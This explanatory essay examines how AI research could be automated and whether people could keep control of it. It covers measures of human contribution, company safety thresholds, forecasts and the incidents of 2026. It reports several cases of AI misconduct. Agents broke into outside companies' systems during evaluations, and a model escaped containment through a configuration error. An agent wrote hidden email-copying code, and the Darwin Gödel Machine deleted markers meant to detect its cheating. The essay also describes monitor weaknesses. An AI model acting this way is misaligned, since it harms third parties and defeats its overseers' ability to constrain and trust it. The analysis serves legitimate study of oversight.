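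The benchmark may exaggerate the change. It covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR noted that progress in the earlier period could have been unusually slow. When METR added other companies' models to the earlier trend, the estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times, according to Globaia. A doubled pace could be a one-time jump, so it doesn't show that the feedback loop has passed the threshold of about 15% per ECI point.

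METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, and its effect multiplies with the others, then AI alone makes progress faster by a factor of:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

This helps to reconcile METR's report with Anthropic's finding in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace, because progress could be twice as fast overall without AI having doubled it. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, though, because METR's range extends well above and below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have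 already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Redwood Research gives as a doubling.

A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be right. Suppose AI made part of the research 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. By the same arithmetic as in the 100-hour project, the research as a whole would go twice as fast if the unchanged part had originally taken about 45% of the time. That part could be people thinking or experiments waiting for computers, so the pace of progress is a poor guide to how much the research still depends on people.

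In interviews, researchers told METR that AI contributes mainly by helping people rather than by working fully autonomously, though they saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

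Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

### Measuring whether people are needed

A person can do very little of the work and still be essential to it. Suppose an agent spends six hours on an experiment, and halfway through a researcher writes one sentence pointing out that the experiment is measuring the wrong thing. The agent has done more than 99% of the work by time, but without that sentence the result would be useless. A researcher on another project who reads and approves every step without changing anything has done much more of the work, but the result would have been the same without her.

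Measuring how much AI research depends on people requires finding out what happens when they contribute less. One of the 14 measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose does this by comparing people alone, AI alone and both together on the same research tasks. If AI alone scores 70 and the combined team scores 90, people add 20 points on those tasks, regardless of what share of the lines they write. The interpretation depends on what people do in the combined team. If they mostly review AI's output, a higher score shows that human review still improves it.

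Several of the other measures also say something about people's role:

| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and reviewing AI | Software can't record mental effort or thinking away from the screen |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run | Whether people choose among AI's proposals or adopt them almost unchanged | Researchers may play down how much they relied on AI |
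| Defects in AI's work, sorted by how much review it received | Whether human review catches mistakes | Mistakes in a scientific analysis may take years to appear |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Where the company requires a person's decision | A person may approve without looking closely |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Hiring can rise while the remaining human tasks hold up the rest |

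Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together, because each can mislead on its own. A company might employ more researchers than ever while AI makes most of its decisions, or give AI few formal permissions while its staff approve whatever it suggests. If AI took a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be a clearer warning than either change alone.

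They also suggest tracking how a company divides its spending between people and computing power. Company accounts already contain this information, so it would be easier to collect than experimental results. But a company can spend a larger share on computing power simply because it is training larger models.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* objects that such measures are lagging proxies and that Chan and colleagues don't clearly specify when automation becomes excessive. This objection matters most to someone deciding when to stop a company. Limited access to evidence is a larger obstacle to finding out how much people still contribute. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

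Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would come closer to measuring what drives progress, because it counts discoveries instead of lines of code. But many advances would be hard to credit to either people or AI. If a researcher suggests a vague idea, an agent tries two hundred versions, and the researcher recognises that one odd result matters, both have made distinct contributions.

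## At what point would people stop being central?

When a researcher's vague idea and an agent's two hundred trials lead to a discovery, nobody can say exactly how much of it came from each, and the same is true of a whole laboratory's work. People might stop being central when they do only a small share of the work, when progress would barely slow without them, when AI could do the research alone, or when they can no longer direct or stop it. These points could be years apart and could come in a different order.

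### A laboratory that needs both

Suppose a laboratory makes 10 units of progress a year. Its AI systems would make 2 without the people, and its people would make 1 without the AI. Losing the people would therefore reduce progress by 8 units, and losing the AI would reduce it by 9. These losses add up to 17, which is more than the 10 units the laboratory makes.

The sum is too large because most of the progress depends on people and AI working together:

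10 − 2 − 1 = 7

Those 7 units disappear if either the people or the AI leave, so adding the two losses counts them twice.

This makes Bostrom's crossover hard to locate. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he models the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

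*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's post on Nick Bostrom's book, quotes his definition of crossover as the point beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by other people's work on it. "Mainly" has a clear meaning if the two efforts add up. In a simple model in the post, the rest of the world helps improve a project that starts at a tenth of the world's size, and crossover comes when the two are equal.

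In the 10-unit laboratory, AI's share depends on who gets credit for the 7 joint units. AI is responsible for 2 of the 10 units if people get all of that credit, and 9 if AI does. Splitting the joint units evenly gives AI 5.5 and people 4.5, which would put the laboratory just past crossover. But an even split is only a convention, so two observers could agree on every fact about the laboratory and still disagree about whether it had reached crossover.

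The post suggests a different wording, in which crossover comes when a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, this saves them only 0.05% of their working time. But if Google's products helped with nearly everything its employees did, improving them all by 10% might make the employees almost 10% more productive. Under this wording, Google would then have reached crossover.

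This version avoids the problem of dividing up credit, but it is a poor measure of whether people are needed. Google could reach crossover in this sense while its employees still did all the work. So could an AI laboratory whose researchers used its own models for everything, even if it still needed every researcher.

A strict reading of Bostrom's definition could also put crossover very late, because the "others" who work on a system include the companies that make its chips and the people who produce its training data. A model could do all of a laboratory's research and still depend mostly on outsiders for its improvement. Bostrom expected AI at around human level to attract much more investment, but a commenter on the post objects that this falls far short of a single project rivalling the rest of the world as a source of its own inputs.

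### Replaceable, needed or in charge

People's share of the work is the easiest criterion to measure but the least informative. Anthropic describes setting research direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. In the 10-unit laboratory, people might do only that part, and progress would still fall by 80% if they left.

The size of that fall is a better test of whether people are needed. Suppose the same laboratory later makes 40 units of progress a year, and would make 36 without its people. Losing them would now reduce its progress by only 10%, so they matter little to its pace, though they could still be in charge.

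The result also depends on how long the people are away. AI might make 36 units in the first year by finishing projects that people had chosen, then only 20 in the second because it chose the next projects badly. A month-long test would miss this drop. A laboratory could learn more by leaving some projects entirely to AI for a year or two and comparing them with similar projects that people still worked on.

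AI can be good enough to replace people who work without it while people are still needed. The 10-unit laboratory would make 2 units of progress with AI alone and 1 with people alone. If the AI costs no more than the people, the research is arguably automatable already, although the laboratory would make 80% less progress without the people. Cunningham and colleagues don't specify in their definition of automatability whether the human researchers may use AI. If they may, the research would be automatable only once AI alone could make 10 units, and people would then add nothing.

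The same laboratory might pass the stricter-sounding test of building a successor with no human involvement. If a successor requires 10 units of progress, the laboratory's AI, at 2 units a year, could build one alone in five years. The full laboratory would take one year, so anyone in a hurry would keep people involved.

When people stop being central also depends a lot on how good the successor has to be. Clark thinks that within a year or two a model could train its successor from start to finish, at least as a proof of concept with a less advanced model. He expects this to be harder with the most capable models, which cost far more and take a great many people to build. Repeating a known recipe on a small model would show that AI can do the engineering, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI could find the next improvement to a leading model.

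PostTrainBench gives some idea of how far AI agents trailed human developers in the spring of 2026. It has agents improve small language models through further training, then compares the results with versions released by the models' own developers. The agents could do the job, but the best of them scored only 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the developers' versions.

Having authority over AI research is separate from being needed to do it. Anthropic describes one future in which AI does most of the development work but people still set research directions and judge results. In another, AI builds its own successors and people shift mostly to oversight and verification. In the second future, people would no longer be needed for the research, but they would still be in charge if they could change its direction or stop it.

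The pace of research is a poor guide to who controls it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. People controlled which models the laboratory trained, even though the total amount of training hardly changed.

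### What happened in chess

Chess has already gone through several of these stages. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, but a person could still improve a computer's play. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Kasparov recounts in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay in the New York Review of Books, that teams of people and computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at directing the programs to examine positions deeply.

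As in the 10-unit laboratory, computers alone did better than people alone, but people and computers together did best. The amateurs' contribution also resembles research judgement, because they decided where the computers should search.

The human contribution then shrank. In November 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested on his blog that freestyle chess might be approaching a turning point. In a 2014 tournament, teams of people and computers still won 53 games, and computers playing alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly in *Wired*. Those totals don't account for the number or strength of the entrants on each side. At the end of 2017, DeepMind reported a match without human teams in which AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, won 28 of 100 games against the leading program Stockfish and drew the rest.

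People's advantage therefore seems to have lasted until at least 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. It probably faded in the second half of the 2010s, but these results don't settle the date.

Even so, a person's contribution is unusually easy to measure in chess. Every game has the same rules and an agreed result, so organisers can compare many games played with and without a person's help. Research has no agreed score, and a laboratory can rarely repeat a project to see how it would have gone without its people. A researcher can also help by changing the question, which is a kind of contribution that chess doesn't allow.

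Chess also has a natural limit, because a human adviser has nothing to add once a computer plays perfectly. Nobody has found a comparable limit in AI research, so people might keep contributing for longer, but it would be harder to notice when they had stopped.

### Acceleration with people, and without them

Acceleration is self-sustaining if it can continue without adding researchers, so a laboratory that already has 1,000 of them could qualify.

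Let E be the total elasticity from the earlier condition, s + (c × u × p), which has to exceed 1. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of:

2^(E − 1)

Two imaginary laboratories show how little the value of E has to do with whether people are involved:

| | Laboratory with 1,000 researchers | Laboratory with no researchers |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.2 | 0.8 |
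| Change in growth rate each time efficiency doubles | 15% faster | 13% slower |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 4 times the original | A quarter of the original |

The first laboratory has reached self-sustaining acceleration, though its people may still be essential. People have left the second laboratory, but its progress is not yet accelerating in this way. AI might do all the research there and progress could still slow because AI has already found the easy improvements.

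But the number of people can affect E. If AI improves while the number of researchers stays the same, the work that only they can do may delay more and more of the rest, as in the 100-hour project. Replacing them could then raise E above 1, but it might make little difference if computing power was limiting the research. Anthropic expects that once AI builds its own successors, the pace will depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

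A laboratory's output alone doesn't show whether it has reached this point. The laboratory that went from 10 units a year to 40 might have done so by buying more computers, and its growth could stop when it stops buying them.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which AI capabilities would become infinite in a finite time. Mathematically, efficiency would do this if E stayed above 1 by a fixed amount forever. They don't expect the elasticities to stay constant, because some part of the process is likely to become a bottleneck.

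### The thresholds AI companies use

The leading companies have had to choose some of these criteria for their safety rules, which define when a model's abilities require stronger precautions. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, whose section on self-improvement dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework the same year, and Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

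| Threshold | What has to happen | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Help to people |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI's ability, or the pace of progress |
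| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Automatability |
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress into one | Pace of progress |

The threshold in Anthropic's policy was previously whether AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. The new threshold is about speed rather than replacing a person, and a company could cross either one first.

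A company can check a threshold based on pace against its own record, but it can cross that threshold while people remain central. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is close to this case, because researchers there said AI contributed mainly by helping people. Pace can also rise for reasons other than AI, such as faster growth in computing power, so somebody still has to work out how much of the change AI caused.

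Google DeepMind's automation threshold comes closest to testing whether AI could replace people. The 10-unit laboratory's problem could still arise, because an AI that could match any one team might do much better with people's help. None of the thresholds measures how far progress would fall if people left, or whether people could still stop the work.

A forecasting researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said of thresholds that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to mark. A company can easily check whether a model has reached a certain score, but the score may have little to do with whether the company still needs its researchers.

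### When people expect it to happen

Published dates for the automation of AI research range from 2027 to the middle of the century, but they refer to different events.

Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that he gives it 30% by 2027. If that means the end of 2027, he expects a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened before then:

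(60 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 43%

Clark means an AI system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, whether or not a company lets it. He bases the forecast on public evidence, including tests on which AI came close to the maximum score in little more than a year. On CORE-Bench, which asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, so his forecast depends heavily on the view that AI research advances gradually.

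OpenAI's target of March 2028 sounds similar, but the company has described it in different ways. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive first spoke of a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle entire research projects. In September 2026, the company described a system that works "under human supervision". OpenAI could meet that version of the target while its staff still chose the research questions and approved every important result. The company also gives no probability of meeting the target.

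The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. As Field and colleagues summarized it for people who hadn't read it, AI begins 2027 doing research tasks that people direct, then pursues open-ended research by itself, and finally improves itself far beyond human ability, faster than people can follow. In the scenario, people lose their role in the work, acceleration becomes self-sustaining, and people lose control, all within a year. The group has since revised its estimates, and a scenario is only one way events could go.

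Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%. These forecasts don't directly concern people's role, because AI could take over the research by 2029 without tripling that growth rate, for example if it ran short of computers.

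In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would pass a much broader test, which required it to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Clark's forecast and the panel's don't directly contradict each other. AI research is one of the occupations in the panel's test, so AI could master it in 2028 and take another two decades to master the rest. That would surprise anyone who expects automated research to speed up progress in general, but it would fit the possibility Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which research skills improve much faster than broader abilities.

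Different definitions also explain why OpenAI can plan for 2028 without expecting to lose its researchers, and why forecasts of acceleration can be more cautious than forecasts of automation. But experts and superforecasters gave very different answers to the same question about speed, which different definitions can't explain.

The interviews by Field and colleagues are a better test because all participants heard the same definitions. The team interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven then at leading AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up people's work, then takes over parts of projects under their direction, and finally completes whole research cycles alone. One professor predicted that at that last stage "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

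They agreed much less about whether AI would reach that point. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a new idea. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics had seen decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and some participants noted that companies have financial reasons to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join a company, so the divide doesn't show which side is right.

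The shared definitions left some ambiguity. They described an intelligence explosion as AI progress that becomes exponential, sustains itself and no longer requires people, and a researcher could doubt any one of these and accept the others. Sixteen participants were sceptical of explosive growth for technical reasons, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

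The team invited 182 researchers, found many of them through papers and workshops on related subjects, and used Claude to classify some of the answers. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, and the reasons people gave are more useful.

Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty lay in recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. One PhD student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

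The participants also suggested evidence that would change their minds. One company researcher was watching for AI that could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. He guessed that this would require about five more doublings, or until about the spring of 2027 at one doubling every four months. Another participant wanted to see an AI system train a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help. The ZGCM-1 team has since trained a model of about that size with AI agents, but people still directed the project.

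Both milestones mostly concern carrying out research, so AI could reach them while people still chose what to study. A researcher at a large technology company proposed testing judgement by seeing whether AI gets better at evaluating research ideas in a field whose papers it has never seen. If it did, he said, he might agree that an intelligence explosion was getting closer.

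## Could people keep control of research they no longer carry out?

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a single system to control, so people could test it before using it and refuse to let it design a successor. If AI instead takes over research one task at a time, there may be no such machine and no obvious point at which to stop handing over tasks.

This matters most for disasters that people could not undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future and have no realistic way to get it back. Disempowerment could begin without a disaster, with people gradually handing over decisions while staying alive and even getting richer. But gradual change also gives them time to notice and correct problems, so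 it could make control either easier or harder to keep.

### Drexler's case for oversight

Drexler argued that people could leave the research loop without giving up control of it. He separated three roles. A participant works inside the loop, for example by approving each experiment, so the research may have to wait for her. A guide sets the goals and assesses the results. A monitor watches where information and computing power go and what the new components can do, and steps in if something looks dangerous. Drexler thought that only participation had to slow the research, so a laboratory that wanted to move faster could stop participating and still guide and monitor the work.

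He also separated basic AI technology from its applications. A better training method can speed up the search for the next one without affecting anyone outside the laboratory. An application such as a medical adviser affects people, and developing it safely takes a lot of human involvement. But that work happens outside the research loop, so developers can take their time while the basic technology improves quickly.

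Drexler expected tasks to be limited in purpose, resources, scope and side effects. A system for studying cancer would run experiments in a particular laboratory, and one for designing AI would propose designs. AI could learn from news, history, law and fiction what people tend to disapprove of. It could then ask for advice when it expected people to be concerned but was unsure whether they would approve. If many copies shared what they learned, one person's correction could improve all of them.

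He saw little reason for companies to hand over strategic decisions. Speed matters in missile defence or financial trading, but choosing a research direction can take days. An AI able to make an excellent decision could instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

However, the adviser might manipulate the person who chooses. Suppose a plan would produce a benefit of 10, and a director has a 50% chance of accepting it. If developers train the adviser to maximise the expected result, the plan scores 5, and the adviser can double that by making the director certain to accept. If they instead score the plan on what would happen if she accepted it, it scores 10 however likely she is to accept, so persuasion adds nothing. Drexler favoured the second method but warned that competition often rewards systems that people find appealing, even when the advice is harmful.

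Gradual development would also let people learn from failures. Drexler expected normal engineering practice to encourage some caution, though he admitted that faster progress would leave more room for bad choices.

He shows that oversight doesn't have to slow every experiment. But monitoring can still slow research when something goes wrong. If a monitor needs a week to investigate a strange result and the loop completes a round every day, the laboratory must either stop the loop or let seven more rounds build on that result.

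### How people could lose control gradually

AI systems already write code, tests and training data for later systems, so their faults can spread. Suppose a model writes tests that miss a certain security mistake. Its successor can make that mistake and still pass those tests, then write new ones with the same gap.

Even fairly safe handovers can add up to a large risk. To take an invented figure, suppose each new model has a 95% chance of keeping a property that made its predecessor safe, and nobody repairs the failures. The chance that the property survives ten handovers is:

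0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Ten handovers might take years while people do the research, but much less time once AI does it.

Fixing one fault may also cause another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote code to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran it. OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that this came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

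Meanwhile, people may not be able to check work as fast as AI produces it. Imagine a laboratory where AI makes 30,000 changes a day and 500 reviewers can each read 20. These are invented numbers, chosen to keep the sum simple:

500 × 20 = 10,000 changes read

The other 20,000, two thirds of the total, go unread. Doubling the number of reviewers would reduce the unread share to one third, but it would return to two thirds as soon as AI's output doubled.

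Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability–control gap" for the difference between what AI can do and people's ability to understand, constrain and interrupt it. They point out that a growing gap isn't necessarily dangerous if the safeguards began with a wide margin, and that even a steady gap may be unsafe. In the example, a single unread change to the monitoring system could matter far more than 20,000 unread changes to the colours of charts.

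The laboratory might also reach this position through a series of sensible decisions. It could first let AI approve corrections to code comments, then changes to tests, then changes to training runs, and finally changes to the monitors. If managers compare each step only with the last one, they may never consider whether AI should approve everything. By the time it does, reviewers may be too out of practice to take the work back.

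Competition makes these steps harder to refuse. A laboratory that keeps a slow human check loses time in every round, while much of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. A rival can skip the check and still get most of that benefit.

### Using AI to check AI

AI can also help with the checking. Drexler proposed using capable AI systems to criticise one another's plans and warn people about problems. Anthropic already uses automated monitors for nearly all of its routine safety screening.

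Suppose 300 of the imaginary laboratory's 30,000 daily changes contain a serious fault, and people recognise every fault they read. If they read 10,000 randomly chosen changes, they would find about 100 faults. An AI reviewer could instead read every change and send people the 10,000 most suspicious. If those included 240 of the faults, people would catch more than twice as many.

But the other 60 faults might all be of a kind the AI reviewer doesn't recognise, perhaps because it learned from the same data as the system that wrote the changes. People reading changes at random would have found about 20 of these faults. Now they would find none and might not know that this kind of fault existed.

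To reduce this risk, people could read 9,000 suspicious changes and pick the other 1,000 at random from the remaining 21,000. They would then find about three of the 60 hidden faults each day, which could be enough to reveal the AI reviewer's weakness. This works only if people can still recognise the faults.

Drexler thought collusion between AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. But two systems can miss the same fault without colluding, so a second AI reviewer helps much less if it has the same weaknesses as the first.

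It is even harder to decide whether to trust an AI's judgement that its successor is safe. Ramana Kumar, the safety researcher who thought a series of local improvements could lead to general intelligence, discussed this with Creighton in 2019. He wanted an agent to be able to build another agent so capable that people could not reason about its safety in advance. People would have to trust the first agent to do some of that reasoning correctly.

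Kumar rejected two simpler solutions. Banning agents from building other agents would mean giving up self-improvement. Allowing only safe improvements, such as extra memory, would require a reliable way to recognise the unsafe ones. He thought anyone who understood self-improvement well enough to tell them apart would probably have solved the whole problem.

Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, explains the difficulty in terms of a "parent" agent and the "child" it builds. Suppose both agents act only when they can prove that an action is safe:

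1. The parent wants to let the child act without checking every action.
2. It must therefore show that the child's proofs of safety are reliable.
3. The child may use the same rules of reasoning as the parent, or an extension of them.
4. The parent must then use its own rules to prove that those rules are reliable.

The last step conflicts with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In Kumar's summary, no sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. The parent could give the child weaker rules and prove them consistent, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

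Kumar's team tried a partial solution called model polymorphism, in which the parent proves that an action is safe for some unspecified number of later steps rather than forever. The team tried to build this in a simple simulated world, using software that checks mathematical proofs. They built much of the groundwork and learned more about what a complete proof would take, but the task was enormous.

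The theorem doesn't directly limit today's laboratories, because they test their models instead of proving them safe. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and they manage by checking one another's work. But testing has a similar weakness when AI writes the tests or can affect them. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers used to detect its cheating. A laboratory therefore needs some checks that the system being tested didn't write and can't change.

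### Keeping people in the research

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes keeping people in the research by design. The two researchers, then at Meta, call this "co-improvement". Developers would train AI to work with people at every stage, from identifying problems to designing experiments and analysing errors. They would also create benchmarks for collaboration, much as companies have done for coding. The aim is for people to improve the AI while it improves their knowledge and research.

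Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would be faster and safer than trying to remove people. Important advances have often combined a new method with new data, as when the image-recognition network AlexNet depended on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers went through many dead ends to find such combinations, and a good AI partner could help them find the next one sooner. Taking part in each step would also give people more chances to steer the research.

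Drexler considers people's participation in research optional as long as they keep guiding and monitoring it, while Weston and Foerster consider it part of the safeguard. Their approach has an advantage because someone who helped to design an experiment is more likely to notice a strange result than someone who reads fifty summaries a day. But it also limits the research to the pace at which people can work.

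Keeping people involved is no disadvantage in a laboratory that makes 10 units of progress a year with them and 2 without them. But AI might improve until the laboratory could make 40 units a year with people and 50 without, because waiting for them would slow the work more than their help would speed it up. Keeping them would then mean giving up a fifth of the possible progress, and competitors might not do the same.

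Weston and Foerster acknowledge that leading laboratories are aiming for self-improving AI. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and even successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. Their speed argument is therefore strongest now and may eventually fail. They want people to remain a necessary part of decisions, but good collaboration can't guarantee that AI will always need them. If AI stops needing them, a law or an agreement between companies might have to keep them involved.

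### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in many of these roles, companies and governments have less reason to look after people's interests.

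These losses could also reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers might use its profits to influence the law, and a government that depends on such companies for revenue might be less willing to resist. Culture could change too if AI produced much of what people read and watch. Each decision to rely more on AI might make sense to the person making it, since refusing could mean falling behind.

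The same thing could happen inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company has good reason to listen to researchers it can't easily replace. If AI could do their jobs, they could still object, but a threat to resign would carry less weight. People could keep their formal authority when they were no longer needed for the work, but lose some of the power behind it.

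However, people can have authority over work that doesn't depend on them. A government can ground an unsafe airliner even if none of its officials could build one, but it needs people who understand the aircraft well enough to say what is wrong, and the power to enforce its decision. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise stress that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people. People may still have the right to decide, other systems to use, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

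### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, but Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the incident a significant loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control and then regained it.

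Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed an incident in August. Google disclosed in September, after a newspaper inquiry, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

These incidents expose a weakness in Drexler's case. The agents were undergoing evaluation, which is part of AI research, but they affected companies outside the laboratory. Drexler claimed only that research *need not* have such direct effects, and that may still be true. But research is isolated from the outside world only if people build that isolation and keep it secure against agents that are getting better at finding ways through.

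The companies responded by stopping some of the work. In August, Anthropic said it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months.

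OpenAI later linked the September pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

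This is a good example of AI helping people check AI. It also shows the problem of trust, because an agent that found a flaw and didn't report it would leave the company with a false sense of security. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that would take more effort to exploit.

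Outside checks have been limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

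The pauses show that the people running the leading companies can still stop training. They are weaker evidence that people can quickly stop agents already at work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in the September incident, and OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before restarting. A pause can also apply to only some models. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, extra training of other models offset most of the fall in computing power.

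The companies did some of the learning from experience that Drexler expected. They searched old records, repaired flaws and let outsiders see more of their work. But the September escape came only about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

### Two weeks or ninety days

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how much depends on a company's discretion. In February, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By September, its chief executive was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up.

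On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first round of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was a precaution, not a response to an incident. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his wider proposal, under which regulators could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one uncooperative company could endanger everyone.

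A waiting period lengthens each round of improvement without changing how much one round helps the next. In Burtsev's model, a loop with a reproduction number of 1.1 and half-year rounds can grow by at most about 19% a year. Adding 14 days to each round lowers the limit to about 18%, and adding 90 days lowers it to about 13%. Even the longer wait would only slow the loop, and people would have to use the extra time to improve their safeguards.

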